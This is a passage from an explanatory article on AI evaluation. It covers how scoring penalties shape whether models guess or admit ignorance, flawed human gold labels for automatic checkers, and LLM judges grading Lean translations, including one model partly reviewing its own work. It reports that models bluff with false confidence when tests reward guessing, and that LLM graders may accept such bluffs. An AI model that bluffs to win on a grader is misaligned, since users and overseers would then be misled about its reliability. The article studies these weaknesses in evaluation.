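This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so guessing is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above that threshold. The table applies different penalties to the two models.

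| Guessing pays above | Points lost for a wrong answer | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −200 |

(Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

They also suggest stating the threshold in the question, so that a model can decline to answer when its confidence is too low. This can work only if the model can estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is to be right. The on-device model that reported an average confidence of about 99% would answer almost everything, even with a 90% threshold.

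Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives is mathematical, so it doesn't show how much false confidence in real models comes from these tests. They also argue that many errors begin earlier, when a model learns from large amounts of text. For example, they would expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once.

Changing the penalty doesn't help when the grader misses the error. Four of the ten tests use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues warn that these models may sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

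### Where checkers get their own gold labels

Developers measure how often an automatic checker is wrong by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, which usually come from people. Doctors label medical answers, and examiners label legal ones. If these people miss an error, a checker that catches it will appear to have made a mistake. Suppose 100 answers are wrong and the human labels identify only 70 of them. A checker that rejected all 100 would disagree with the labels 30 times, while one that missed the same 30 errors would seem perfect.

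Using several AI judges doesn't remove the need for independent evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the Lean translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, but Zhang and colleagues caution that this agreement isn't independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make related errors.

A judge that works well on one model may do badly on a newer one. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 83% of each model's translations. It rejected 54 translations that Lean had accepted, but a more careful review found that only four of them were mistranslations. The newer models made so few errors that most of these rejections were the judge's mistakes.

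Claude Opus 5.5 carried out part of that review, so it was partly judging its own work. The researchers had tested the review method against human verdicts, but on translations by the older GPT-5.2 agent. Lean provided some evidence that didn't depend on anyone's opinion by proving that the two translations in each of nine pairs were logically equivalent, even though GPT-5.2 had graded them differently.
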